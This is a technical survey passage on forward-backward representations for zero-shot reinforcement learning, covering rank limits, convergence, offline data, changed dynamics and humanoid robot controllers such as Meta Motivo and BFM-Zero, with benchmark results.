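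Rewards for being in a broad region consist mostly of long waves. If one unbroken half of the ring gives a reward of 1 and the other half gives 0, the sine and cosine with the longest wavelength account for 81 percent of the variation in reward. They account for none of it if every second state gives the reward instead.

Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, correct part of this argument. An agent that compares individual actions needs accurate predictions for every state, not just on average. By that stricter standard, the successor measure is not approximately low-rank, because it includes the first few steps, before the short waves have died out. A version that skips the first k steps is:

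$$M_k=P^k(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$$

On the ring of 100 states with a discount factor of 0.99, skipping five steps lowers the one-cycle wave's factor from 84 to 83 and the ten-cycle wave's from 5 to 1.7. In a small maze, agents using low-rank approximations reached goals best when k, the number of skipped steps, was greater than zero. But the shifted measure leaves out reward from the skipped steps, so a large k makes it harder to choose the right action close to a goal.

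The ring argument also assumes a policy that spreads out. FB uses the same B for all its policies, including those that walk to one spot and stop. To predict all of these accurately, B has to separate every stopping place from its neighbors, which requires short waves. A short vector should therefore work better for rewards spread over regions than for rewards at exact positions.

### Does training converge?

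Even with enough dimensions, training would not be guaranteed to find the solution. For a fixed policy, repeated Bellman backups do converge, because each one is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times its previous value.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the FB update is not a contraction, using the fact that rotating F and B together leaves F·B unchanged. The simplest case in the fork world is to reverse the signs of both maps. This leaves all the predicted visits the same but changes the sign of F·z, so for the same z the agent now prefers the actions it used to rank lowest. With the task vector of the buyer who wants only copper, the original agent goes left at M, while the reversed one goes right or takes the centre. After the next update, the two agents predict different results for going forward from S, which couldn't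 happen under a contraction because their predictions were identical before the update.

Q-learning also chooses actions from the values it is learning, yet with an exact table its update is a contraction. Unlike FB, it updates the same values it uses to choose actions. FB updates F·B but chooses actions using F·z, and two pairs of maps with the same F·B can have different F·z.

This rules out the standard proof of convergence, but training may still converge. FB also has many exact solutions, because rotating one and relabeling its task vectors gives another. No proof could therefore show that training always reaches the same solution. Zheng and colleagues call convergence an open problem.

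They also tested FB in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. From the first state, the agent can move to either of the other two, which it can never leave. They used nine dimensions, one for each state-action pair, so a lack of dimensions could not explain any errors. They trained FB on the exact visits of its current policies instead of sampled transitions. After 100,000 training steps, the squared error in the predicted visits was still about 0.04. Other learning rates, other network designs and a second environment with five states did not fix this.

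A simplified version of FB, described below, reduced its errors to below one in ten million within 40,000 steps. The comparison is uneven because the simplified version fits the visits of a single fixed policy, while FB must fit those of a different policy for every z. The FB policies were close to optimal, diverging from the best policies by 0.01 on average. The experiment shows that training stopped short of an exact solution, but not that the agent behaved badly.

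### One-step FB

One-step FB, the simplified version, removes z from F's inputs and takes the next action in the training target from the data instead of from the agent's policy. F and B therefore learn the successor measure of the policy that collected the data, and that policy doesn't change during training. The agent still computes z as the average of r(s, a)B(s, a) and takes the action with the highest F(s, a)·z.

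This amounts to one round of policy improvement on the behavior in the data, so the agent may miss the best policy even if F and B are exact. Suppose a buyer at the fork pays 1 for a delivery with both metals, 0.5 for copper alone and nothing for tin alone. If the agent that produced the data chose at random, going forward from S is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.45, while going left is worth 0.5. The one-step agent therefore goes left and earns 0.5. An exact FB agent values going forward on the assumption that it will take the centre at M, so it goes forward and earns 0.9.

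Zheng and colleagues implemented all seven methods they compared themselves, because earlier papers had published inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. The first four rows below are average returns, out of 250 for the robot arm and 1,000 for the others, and the remaining rows are success rates in percent. ICVF learns its features by predicting where an agent would go under many possible intentions.

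| Environment | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 (HILP) |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 (ICVF) |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 (HILP) |
| Cube, drawer and window | 6 | 8 | 19 (HILP) |
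| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 (TD-JEPA) |
| Cube, drawer and window, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 (TD-JEPA) |

One-step FB beats FB in eight of the ten environments and loses on the walker and in the maze with teleporters. On average, it scores 1.4 times as high as FB, but this falls to about 1.2 without the four-legged robot and the robot arm. It is well behind the best methods on several goal-reaching tasks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a reward at a single goal reduces the task vector to one value of B, while HILP and ICVF learn something closer to a distance to the goal.

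The researchers tuned both methods separately for each environment, but all the scores come from one set of implementations, so the ranking may not hold in other setups.

Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods again in ant mazes. One-step FB succeeded 35 percent of the time in the medium maze, compared with 47 percent for FB. The rates were 23 and 21 percent in the large maze, and 8 and 25 percent in the one with teleporters. Giving up further rounds of improvement therefore seems to make little difference to success rates in some environments and to lower them a lot in others.

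Zheng and colleagues tried between 25 and 512 dimensions for one-step FB and found that adding more didn't consistently help, so the rank limit is probably not the main obstacle in the tasks they tested.

### Objectives that are not sums of reward

Even an exact FB representation covers only objectives that are expected sums of reward. Some goals don't have this form, such as visiting all places equally often, copying someone who behaves randomly, or earning as much reward as possible while keeping time in a certain area below a limit. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) allows the objective to be any differentiable function of the expected visits.

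Ordinary FB is not enough for some objectives. Suppose a world has one state and two actions, and the objective is to take both actions equally often. The best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. But FB only has to learn an optimal policy for each reward, and for any reward, always taking one of the two actions is optimal. FB may therefore not learn the policy that mixes them equally.

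Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness to each policy's objective during training, which makes an action's probability rise exponentially with its value. Two actions of equal value each get half the probability, and a difference of 1.1 makes the split 75 to 25. The length of the task vector controls the size of the bonus. The policy is uniformly random when the length is 0 and nearly deterministic when it is close to 1.

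With exact training and unlimited dimensions, this family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any differentiable objective. The proof doesn't identify the task vector that gives this policy, so the agent has to search for it. In their first tests, Bagatella and colleagues sampled 1,024 vectors, estimated each policy's visits and kept the best policy. Estimates from F·B were often poor, so they trained a separate generative model of future states.

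One set of tests used a world where the agent picks a point on a plane and stays there. With the generative model, FB and soft FB both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. On exploring evenly, soft FB scored 0.90 and FB 0.37. On an objective with a constraint, soft FB scored 0.65 and FB 0, but soft FB's result varied widely across just three training runs. On standard control tasks, soft FB with little randomness matched FB or did slightly better, so the larger family of policies did not reduce ordinary performance.

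Expected visits still leave out how outcomes vary between episodes. An agent that splits every episode evenly between two rooms can have the same expected visits as one that tosses a coin at the start and stays in one of the rooms throughout. Someone who cares about the worst episodes needs to distinguish the two agents. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) describes how to learn a distribution over patterns of future visits. Given a reward function, the agent can then calculate how risky a policy is without further training. This method evaluates a given policy but does not find a better one.

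*Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a distribution, but to choose actions. One model learns which feature totals are possible from each state, given the behavior in the data. A second model learns which action leads toward a chosen total. From S in the fork world, the possible totals are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.72, 0.72). If both metals sell for 1, the agent picks (0.72, 0.72) and goes forward. The method needs no library of policies, and it can combine parts of a good route from different episodes in the data.

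The method assumes a deterministic environment. If an action yielded two units of copper half the time and nothing otherwise, the model would list (2, 0) as possible, and the agent would choose the action as though it always yielded two units. Rewards must still be weighted sums of the features.

### Switching policies on long routes

Stojanovic and Proutiere start from the possibility that FB is most reliable over short distances. Their agent follows one policy, π_w, until it reaches a subgoal w, and then switches to another policy, π. Counting the present as a visit, they prove that the successor measure of the whole route follows from those of the two policies:

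$$M^{\text{switch}}(s,s')=M^{\pi_w}(s,s')-\kappa\,M^{\pi_w}(w,s')+\kappa\,M^{\pi}(w,s'),\qquad \kappa=\frac{M^{\pi_w}(s,w)}{M^{\pi_w}(w,w)}$$

The factor κ is the expected discount when the agent reaches w. The formula starts with the visits under π_w, subtracts those that would come after reaching w, and adds the visits under π from w onward.

In the earlier corridor, the copper is two steps to the left, so κ is 0.81. The copper policy alone earns 0.9. From the copper, the tin policy earns 0.66, so switching to it there adds 0.81 × 0.66 = 0.53 and brings the total to 1.43. The agent can calculate this before it sets out, whereas with GPI it turned toward the tin only after it had collected the copper.

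Their algorithm, FBπ-Switch, uses the formula to train a policy that picks subgoals, and a second policy carries them out. In practice, the researchers dropped one term of the formula because the network had trouble learning it. The table shows percentage success rates in the ant mazes. HIQL, an earlier method, also picks subgoals but is designed for reaching goals rather than for general rewards.

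| Maze | FB | FB with subgoals | FBπ-Switch without subgoals | FBπ-Switch | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 47 | 50 | 70 | 87 | 93 |
| Large | 21 | 20 | 37 | 66 | 73 |
| Giant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| With teleporters | 25 | 13 | 29 | 40 | 42 |

Subgoals helped FBπ-Switch but did little for ordinary FB. To find out why, Stojanovic and Proutiere used the FBπ-Switch policy to pursue subgoals chosen with FB. Success in the large maze rose by 90 percent relative to FB with subgoals, so FB's subgoals were useful, but its policy was bad at reaching them. FBπ-Switch also had the best average return on tasks with rewards in several regions of the large and giant mazes. Every method almost always failed to reach a single distant goal in the giant maze.

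## Training data and changed environments

An agent with a forward-backward representation can take on a new reward in seconds, but it combines that reward with predictions learned from a fixed set of transitions. Replacing the reward does not correct these predictions, which can be wrong where data are missing and go out of date when the environment changes.

### Actions missing from the data

Suppose the stored data for the fork with copper and tin include every action except going right at M, and a buyer pays 1 for copper alone. The data don't determine the value of going right at M, so the network's estimate depends on how it extrapolates from other actions. If the estimate is 1.5, the policy goes right at M, and the training target for going forward from S becomes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Going left is correctly valued at 1, so the agent goes forward, turns right and earns nothing. An agent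 that could act during training would try going right at M and correct the estimate.

As in GPI, choosing the highest-valued action favors overestimates, and when training uses only stored data, no new experience corrects them. This problem affects Q-learning for one reward and FB for every task vector.

In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) found that FB's predicted values in a maze rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, although the agents' actual returns were low. They also removed every leftward action from a maze dataset. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals, but FB reached neither.

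Their remedy, conservative FB, adds a penalty to the usual loss. Leaving out a term that keeps μ from concentrating on a single action, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{FB}+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot z\right]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot z\right]\right)$$

Here μ favors the actions with the highest current estimates, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of actions in the data. With this penalty, the agent reached both goals in the maze.

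A second version penalizes the predicted visits F·B, so the agent predicts few visits to any state after an unfamiliar action. This is cautious only if rewards are never negative, as Jeen and colleagues assume. If some states have negative rewards, predicting fewer visits to them makes an unfamiliar action look safer.

On 17 tasks, with each dataset cut to 100,000 transitions, FB scored 99, the version that penalizes visits 136, and the version that penalizes values 148. The last score was about 20 percent higher than that of a conventional conservative method trained on each task's own reward. On the full datasets, the penalized versions had little advantage over FB, with the three methods scoring 256, 271 and 267 respectively. On data collected for a single task, FB reached only a tenth of the conventional method's score. Penalizing values multiplied FB's score by 6.8, but it was still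 lower than the conventional method's.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that FB networks trained on the simulated walker predicted many negative values for expected visits, along with others that were far too large. Expected visits can't be negative, so the negative values can be recognized as errors without a reward. Penalizing visits only partly corrected the predictions.

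BREEZE learns a state value V(s, z) from stored actions alone, with the same kind of asymmetric loss as HILP, and uses that value in the training target for F·z. A diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, learns to propose actions like those in the data, with more weight on the better ones. The agent takes the proposed action with the highest F·z. BREEZE also gives F and B more expressive networks. The table gives average scores for BREEZE and earlier methods over three simulated bodies and four datasets.

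| Method | Full datasets | 100,000 transitions from each |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 366 | 193 |
| FB, penalty on values | 341 | 211 |
| FB, penalty on visits | 368 | 198 |
| HILP | 413 | not tested |
| BREEZE | 442 | 311 |

The penalties helped much less here than in Jeen and colleagues' tests, but BREEZE scored much higher than the other methods on the small datasets. The scores come from the best point during training, which a user without task rewards could not identify. BREEZE also needs more computation because it runs the diffusion model to choose actions.

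### Training tasks that match the data

The choice of training tasks affects how much an agent learns from the same data. Many methods draw z uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of these directions correspond to tasks on which every policy earns about the same return. If ψ^π lists a policy's expected feature totals from the start, then

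$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(\psi^{\pi}\cdot z)\right]=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

where the λ's measure how much these totals vary between policies along d perpendicular directions. Suppose policies differ along only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each. With 50 features, the average variance in return is 0.1, and with 1,000 features it is 0.005. Training errors can then hide the difference between good and bad policies.

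Bendib and colleagues take random segments of the recorded data, add up the discounted features along each one, and scale the result to length 1. Of all task vectors of that length, the resulting z gives the segment the highest discounted return. They fit a smooth distribution to 10,000 such vectors and draw the training tasks from it.

This raised performance by an average of 20 percent and improved results in 13 of 15 tests. In one comparison, the score rose from 464 to 579 on the cheetah, from 560 to 611 on the walker and from 634 to 704 on the four-legged robot. With 750 or more features, uniform sampling almost failed on the cheetah and the walker, while the new method stayed fairly stable. The gain over common FB practice may be smaller, because FB usually takes half its task vectors from stored states. The new method also gives few training tasks to behaviors that are possible but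 rare in the recordings, which ties the agent more closely to its data.

### Letting FB collect its own data

If no suitable data exist, the agent has to explore while it learns. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports that when a simulated four-legged robot explored by following policies for random task vectors, its stored experience became less varied and contained few fast movements. FB therefore had too little data to learn fast running. Penalizing the robot for dragging its feet made its gait more natural but reduced exploration further, probably because a robot that stands still avoids the penalty.

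The proposed method, FB-MEBE, estimates how common each velocity is in the stored data and picks rare ones as goals. It weights each state by roughly the inverse square of its estimated density, so a state in a region a tenth as dense gets about 100 times the weight. The robot follows the policy for B(g), where g is the chosen state. It uses these goals 80 percent of the time and random task vectors otherwise. A related 2025 method by Núria Armengol Urpí and others explores with the task vectors expected to reduce the network's uncertainty most.

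FB-MEBE had the highest average return on 17 velocity tasks. On 17 body-orientation tasks, it only matched a version that picked stored states without favoring rare ones, and it did worse at small tilts, which the robot encounters often anyway. The policies worked on a real Unitree Go2 robot without further training. The robot could be steered by joystick to walk forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees, or to turn while keeping its body 0.32 metres above the ground.

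Training the robot required no recordings of animal or human movement, but its designers still had to anticipate the kind of task. They trained it to vary either its velocity or its orientation, and gave B only the body's velocity, rotation, orientation and height.

### Hidden states and changed dynamics

FB also assumes that the agent observes the complete state. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, added noise to the inputs of different parts of FB. Noise in the inputs to F and the policy makes the agent misjudge its current state and what will follow from its actions. Noise in the input to B makes the agent match rewards to the wrong states during task inference, so it computes the wrong z.

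Their solution, also part of Jeen's thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gives F, B and the policy each a memory network that summarizes the last 32 observations and actions. This improved performance when sensor readings were noisy or dropped to zero 20 percent of the time. It also helped with hidden changes to the robot's body, because the robot's response to its recent actions contains information about its mass. The agents trained with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, and were tested at the usual values and at double those values, which is outside the training range.

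Training on several environments can make FB worse if the agent can't tell which one it is in. Suppose that both metals sell for 1, and that in half of the training episodes at the fork, the door is locked and going forward ends the episode with no reward. FB averages the two cases and values going forward at half of 1.44, or 0.72. The agent therefore always takes the 1 at S, even when the door is open and going forward is worth 1.44. A short recording from the current environment would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

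Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, give FB such a recording, without rewards. A transformer, a network that can process a whole set of transitions together, turns the recording into a vector h that describes the environment, and F takes h as an extra input. A second version also draws the training task vectors from directions near h, so that tasks from different environments interfere less. In tests on mazes with changing layouts and an ant robot in changing wind, returns were up to twice those of earlier methods. The maze agents trained on 30 layouts and also improved on 20 new ones, while the ant trained on 16 winds and was tested on four new ones. All the test environments were variations on the training environments.

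Searching for a different task vector can also compensate for some changes in the environment. *BFM-Zero* (2025) used this method on a real humanoid with 4 kilograms added to its torso, extending its one-legged stand from less than 5 seconds to more than 15. The search changed only the task vector and left the network's learned predictions as they were.

### The comparison with meta-reinforcement learning

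Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks with known rewards so that it can adapt to a new task within a few episodes. After work showed that FB can infer its task while acting, researchers could compare it with meta-reinforcement learning under the same conditions. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in the ColorGrid environment.

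ColorGrid is a square grid in which each cell has a hidden reward, and the agent should find the best cell and stay there. A hidden shuffle also relabels the cells in the agent's observations, so when the agent moves to an adjacent cell, its observed position jumps somewhere unrelated. Each shuffle acts as a new environment, and each set of cell rewards acts as a new objective. Grigsby and colleagues varied the number of training shuffles and training rewards separately, then gave agents six episodes of 80 steps to adapt on a 9-by-9 grid. All agents trained on data from random movement. The behavioral foundation model was whichever of FB and TD-JEPA did better.

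When trained on one shuffle, the behavioral foundation model adapted to new rewards regardless of how many reward functions the training set contained, because its training did not use them. Its performance collapsed when it was trained on several shuffles. The meta-learning agent improved with more shuffles and rewards, but it needed many of both to perform about as well on new tasks as on training tasks.

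This is a harsh test of changed environments because the same observation can correspond to different places. The offline data also put meta-learning at a disadvantage, since meta-learning usually collects its own data. Milder changes hurt performance less. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, training with varied wind and gravity raised the error in following recorded motions from 117 to 133 under familiar conditions. Adding a learned estimate of the current dynamics reduced it to 122. Under unfamiliar dynamics, the error was 195 without varied training, 152 with it, and 146 with both varied training and the estimate.

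Grigsby and colleagues combined the two approaches in a system called MetaBFM. A sequence model estimates the current dynamics from recent experience and adds the estimate to the state. The policy then maximizes a mixture of two action values:

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{SF}+\alpha\,Q_R$$

Q_SF is the usual ψ·z. A second network learns Q_R from the task's actual reward, weighted by β, plus an exploration bonus, weighted by 1 − β. The policy trains on many values of α and β, so the user can set them after training. If both are 0, the agent follows the inferred task vector. If both are 1, it is a meta-learning agent, and if α is 1 and β is 0, it only explores.

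In one test, agents had to reach hidden goals on a circle in an unknown wind. Training included no goals in one quarter of the circle. MetaBFM nearly matched meta-learning on goals in the other three quarters. In the excluded quarter, it did much better when following z, and it kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on sequences of three episodes.

Another test used a walker with 10,000 different bodies and rewarded only walking forward. With both weights at 1, MetaBFM walked about as well as the meta-learning agent, while following z worked noticeably worse. But when the task was to walk backward, crouch or walk while crouching, meta-learning failed, while following z worked better and better with experience.

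On a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM performed as well as meta-learning on the 45 training tasks but had almost no success on five new ones, regardless of how it chose actions. It could learn to move the gripper to a hidden target in all 50 environments, but the researchers had picked the targets from places it had reached during exploration. These arm results come from a single training run. Users must also choose α and β for each new task.

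The failure on the five new arm tasks shows that the phrase "reward-agnostic world knowledge" has to be read narrowly. These agents learn where a family of policies leads in one environment, as far as one dataset covers it. Estimating the dynamics extends this to a range of similar environments. The reward can change freely within those limits, but no reward or task vector can make an agent perform a skill it never learned.

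## Humanoid bodies: from simulation to a real robot

Useful skills are especially hard to learn with a humanoid body. A point moving at random in a small maze eventually visits every room, but a humanoid that moves its joints at random falls over, so it mostly experiences falling and lying on the floor. The FB loss also has no term that favors walking over twitching on the ground.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* reports that FB trained on data with such poor coverage tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about. The evidence for this collapse comes from a simpler two-legged walker. To test whether better data would be enough on a humanoid, the researchers gave an offline version of FB all 30 million transitions that their own agent had collected. It still did much worse than that agent.

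### Learning from recorded people

FB-CPR (FB with conditional policy regularization) adds recordings of human movement to FB training. The recordings show how the body moved but not which joint commands would reproduce the movement, so the agent has to find the commands by acting in a simulator. FB-CPR computes a task vector z for each clip by averaging B over the clip's states, as in imitation from a demonstration. The policy for that z should then make the simulated body move like the person in the clip.

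A discriminator, a network that learns to tell two sources of data apart, checks whether it does. It takes a state and a task vector and outputs D, the estimated probability that the state comes from the clip and not from the policy. The agent gets the reward

$$\log\frac{D(s,z)}{1-D(s,z)}$$

If a posture makes up 6 percent of the clip and 2 percent of the states the policy visits, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.75 and the reward is 1.1. If the percentages are the other way round, the reward is −1.1, and if they are equal, it is 0. A critic Q learns the discounted sum of these rewards, and the actor maximizes

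$$F(s,a,z)\cdot z+\alpha\,Q(s,a,z)$$

where α sets the strength of the imitation. Training draws z from the clips, from states the agent has visited and from random directions, so the agent also practices tasks that no clip shows.

Removing F·z from this objective made the agent worse at both earning rewards and following motions, so imitation alone doesn't explain the results. Removing z from the discriminator's input left the agent's rewards about the same but made it follow motions less accurately. Any human-looking posture could then score well with the discriminator, whichever clip the agent was supposed to copy.

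### Meta Motivo in simulation

The resulting model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated body with 23 movable parts, whose state is described by 358 numbers. It learned from 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours. The researchers tested it on 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 clips kept out of training. They compared it with agents trained separately for each reward, pose or clip, and with a planner that could try out actions in the true simulator.

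Goal-TD3 in the table uses one network for all poses and clips. ASE, an earlier method, also learns from motion recordings and accepts new rewards without retraining.

| Method | Average return on rewards | Poses reached | New clips followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent trained for each task | 250 | 98% | 94% |
| Planner with the true simulator | 179 | 73% | not tested |
| Goal-TD3 | not applicable | 44% | 91% |
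| ASE | 106 | 22% | 40% |
| FB-CPR | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| FB-CPR, 288 million parameters | 180 | 66% | 84% |

FB-CPR reached 61 percent of the specialists' performance on rewards and 73.4 percent overall. The overall figure is an average of seven metrics, four of which measure how well it follows clips, where it was strongest. Giving rewards, poses and clips equal weight lowers the average to about 68 percent. The largest version reached 72 percent on rewards.

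The planner earned about 18 percent more reward than the standard FB-CPR model, but needed at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps, or ten seconds of movement. FB-CPR needed 12 seconds: seven to label stored states with rewards, three to compute z and two to run the policy. The 12 seconds exclude pretraining, which took 30 million steps, or about 12 days of simulated time. Pretraining is therefore worthwhile only if people use the model for many tasks.

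The researchers also showed 50 people clips of humanoids controlled by FB-CPR and by TD3, the standard algorithm used to train the specialists for rewards and poses. In the reward tasks, the raters judged the two about equally successful, although TD3 had earned more reward. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83 percent of cases and TD3 in 4 percent. In the pose tasks, the figures were 69 and 6 percent.

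A reward for moving forward at a certain speed doesn't specify what to do with the arms, so TD3 may do anything with them that doesn't reduce its reward. FB-CPR fills such gaps with movements like those in the recordings. This imitation probably also lowers its reward somewhat. TD3 tended to reach poses faster with less natural movements, and the researchers suspect that the recordings biased FB-CPR away from such movements.

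FB-CPR did poorly on tasks very unlike the recordings, especially movements on the ground, and it sometimes looked unnatural when falling or standing up. It also couldn't navigate or handle objects, because its state described only its own body.

### BFM-Zero on a real robot

*BFM-Zero*, released in November 2025, applied this method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The simulator supplies 463 numbers about the robot's body, including its height and speed. The policy receives only 64, which the real robot can also obtain: joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation speed and the direction of gravity. To make up for the missing information, the policy also receives the readings and actions from the last four steps. F, B and the critics use the full state during training.

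The simulator also varied the friction and the masses of the robot's parts, added sensor noise and pushed the robot, so that the policy wouldn't rely on one exact version of the physics. Penalty rewards discouraged movements that could damage the robot or that the simulator models badly, such as pushing joints to their limits, changing actions abruptly and letting the feet slip. A second critic, Q_R, learned the discounted sum of these penalties. The actor's full objective is

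$$F(s,a,z)\cdot z+\lambda_D\,Q_D(s,a,z)+\lambda_R\,Q_R(s,a,z)$$

where Q_D is the critic for human-like movement. A user who writes a new reward changes z, and with it the reward behind the first term. The reward behind Q_D also depends on z, because the discriminator judges a state by the clips associated with that task vector, but it always favors recorded human movement. Only the penalties behind Q_R are the same for every task. The user's reward doesn't affect the weights λ_D and λ_R, which the designers set before training.

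Removing the penalties barely changed scores in simulation and sometimes improved them. On the real robot, removing the penalties caused large control inputs and imprecise foot placement, which made the robot highly unstable.

The main tests in simulation covered tracking, 24 rewards and a set of poses. Each error below combines the errors of all 29 joints. If the error were spread evenly, 1.1 would be about 12 degrees per joint. The maximum return is 500.

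| Version and test | Tracking error | Average return | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, fixed physics | 1.07 | 299 | 1.03 |
| BFM-Zero, randomized physics | 1.10 | 222 | 1.14 |
| BFM-Zero, different simulator | 1.08 | 207 | 1.10 |
| Same, with motions and poses from a new collection | 1.03 | not tested separately | 1.47 |

The restrictions needed for a real robot raised the tracking error by only 2.5 percent but lowered the return on rewards by 26 percent. Task inference may explain part of that drop, since some random samples of stored states produced very poor policies even for a reward as simple as standing still. The researchers suspect that randomized physics made the stored states too varied for small samples. In another test, labeling states from the human recordings gave better policies for ordinary walking, while labeling the agent's own experience gave better ones for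 turning and crouching.

The real G1 danced, walked in several styles and moved smoothly from one pose to another. When a pose was physically impossible, the robot settled close to it. It also performed tasks defined by rewards for walking speed, wrist height and pelvis height, and adding two rewards together made it walk backward with its arms raised. After someone dragged it to the floor, it stood up and returned to a pose with its arms stretched out, although the task vector specified only that pose.

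These are mostly demonstrations without success rates, but the researchers measured tracking errors for six motions. The errors averaged 1.14 on the robot, 42 percent higher than the 0.80 in simulation with randomized physics. Part of the gap may come from the robot's starting pose, which didn't match the start of the recording.

The researchers corrected some failures, such as the unsteady one-legged stand under extra weight, by searching in simulation for better task vectors. For a leap on ground with different friction, they searched for a sequence of task vectors, which reduced the tracking error by about 29 percent. They say the robot's range of behavior depends on the motions used in training, and that more complex movements will require better adaptation during use.

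### Places, terrain and objects

Several systems from 2026 extend BFM-Zero by giving the agent information about more than its own body. *S-BFM* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the robot's position and heading to the input of B and trains B to retain them, so a goal can be a posture in a particular place. But when the goal was to lie face down two metres away, the robot sometimes lay down immediately and then couldn't get there.

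To fix this, Yang and colleagues froze B and the policy and trained a second network to choose a new task vector at every step, based on the goal and the time left. This network learned from recorded movements, in which people walk to a place before lying down. In simulation, the full system reached 75 percent of goals up to 4 metres away, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier method, but it stayed in place for five seconds in only 35 percent of trials. In a test with a series of timed targets, it reached about 85 percent by the deadline, but only 17 percent within 0.3 seconds of the requested time, because it was usually early.

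*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a depth camera but keeps terrain out of B's input. A reward for walking forward therefore produces the same z on a flat floor and on stairs, and the policy adjusts the robot's steps to the terrain. With z alone, the robot sometimes drifted to one side or marched in place in front of an obstacle, so *P-BFM* adds separate commands for heading and speed. Each command has its own critic, which brings the actor's objective to five terms.

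On 994 new motions over varied terrain, the robot recovered from pushes in 61 percent of trials with P-BFM and 17 percent with UFO, a faster implementation of the BFM-Zero approach that doesn't use a camera. A recovery counted only if the robot returned to the right heading and speed, so the new commands gave P-BFM an advantage that didn't come from its camera. Without the heading command, P-BFM's recovery rate fell to 40 percent.

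In *I-BFM*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent to handle objects by adding a box's position, speed and contact with the hands to the state, and by using recordings of people moving boxes. The table compares their agent with OmniContact, which plans a movement and then follows it. "After a fall" means the researchers knocked the robot down halfway through the task.

| Task | I-BFM | OmniContact | I-BFM after a fall | OmniContact after a fall |
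|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 94% | 93% | 89% | 1% |
| Pushing | 75% | 42% | 74% | 3% |
| Kicking | 70% | 1% | 60% | 0% |

The two were about equally good at carrying until something went wrong. A planned movement is of little use once the robot has fallen, whereas the policy for z chooses an action from whatever state the robot is in. However, Han and colleagues still had to work out the order of the steps. They wrote a separate reward for each phase of a task, such as approaching, lifting and putting down, and the system switches task vectors according to distance, contact and progress. A real G1 carried, pushed and kicked a 0.7-kilogram box in a room with a motion-capture system, but Han and colleagues give no success rates for these tests.

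### Controllers that track motion

The main rivals to these systems learn one task, following a reference motion, from very large collections of recordings, and don't use successor features. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 42-million-parameter network on 700 hours of motion capture, using 128 graphics processors for a week. By comparison, BFM-Zero used about 2.4 hours of recordings.

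SONIC followed 98.5 percent of clips with unfamiliar content in simulation, and 123 of 124 motions on a real G1 robot. A clip counted as a failure only if the height of the body, hands or feet was off by more than 25 centimetres, so drifting across the floor wasn't a failure. FB-CPR's 84 percent comes from a different body, different clips and a different criterion, so comparing it with SONIC's 98.5 percent doesn't show which method tracks better.

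A tracker needs a motion to follow, and other models can supply one. SONIC uses a planner for commands such as walking speed and style, and a second model that generates motions from text, video or music. SONIC has no equivalent of B for turning a reward function into a command. This matters mainly to users who can score the outcome but don't know what movement they want, and FB offers them a more direct route.

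*Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that tripling the number of recorded clips from a single collection improved a tracker little, because the additional clips showed similar movements. Adding other collections helped considerably with motions from new sources. Dependence on recordings is therefore a problem for trackers as well as for BFM-Zero.

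Direct comparisons between FB and tracking have so far been uneven. *BFM-Zero* reports about half the tracking error of GMT, a general motion tracker, after training for 200 million simulated steps, compared with GMT's 6.8 billion. But one of the two test sets was BFM-Zero's own training data, and much of GMT's error came from motions on the ground, because GMT can't stand up.

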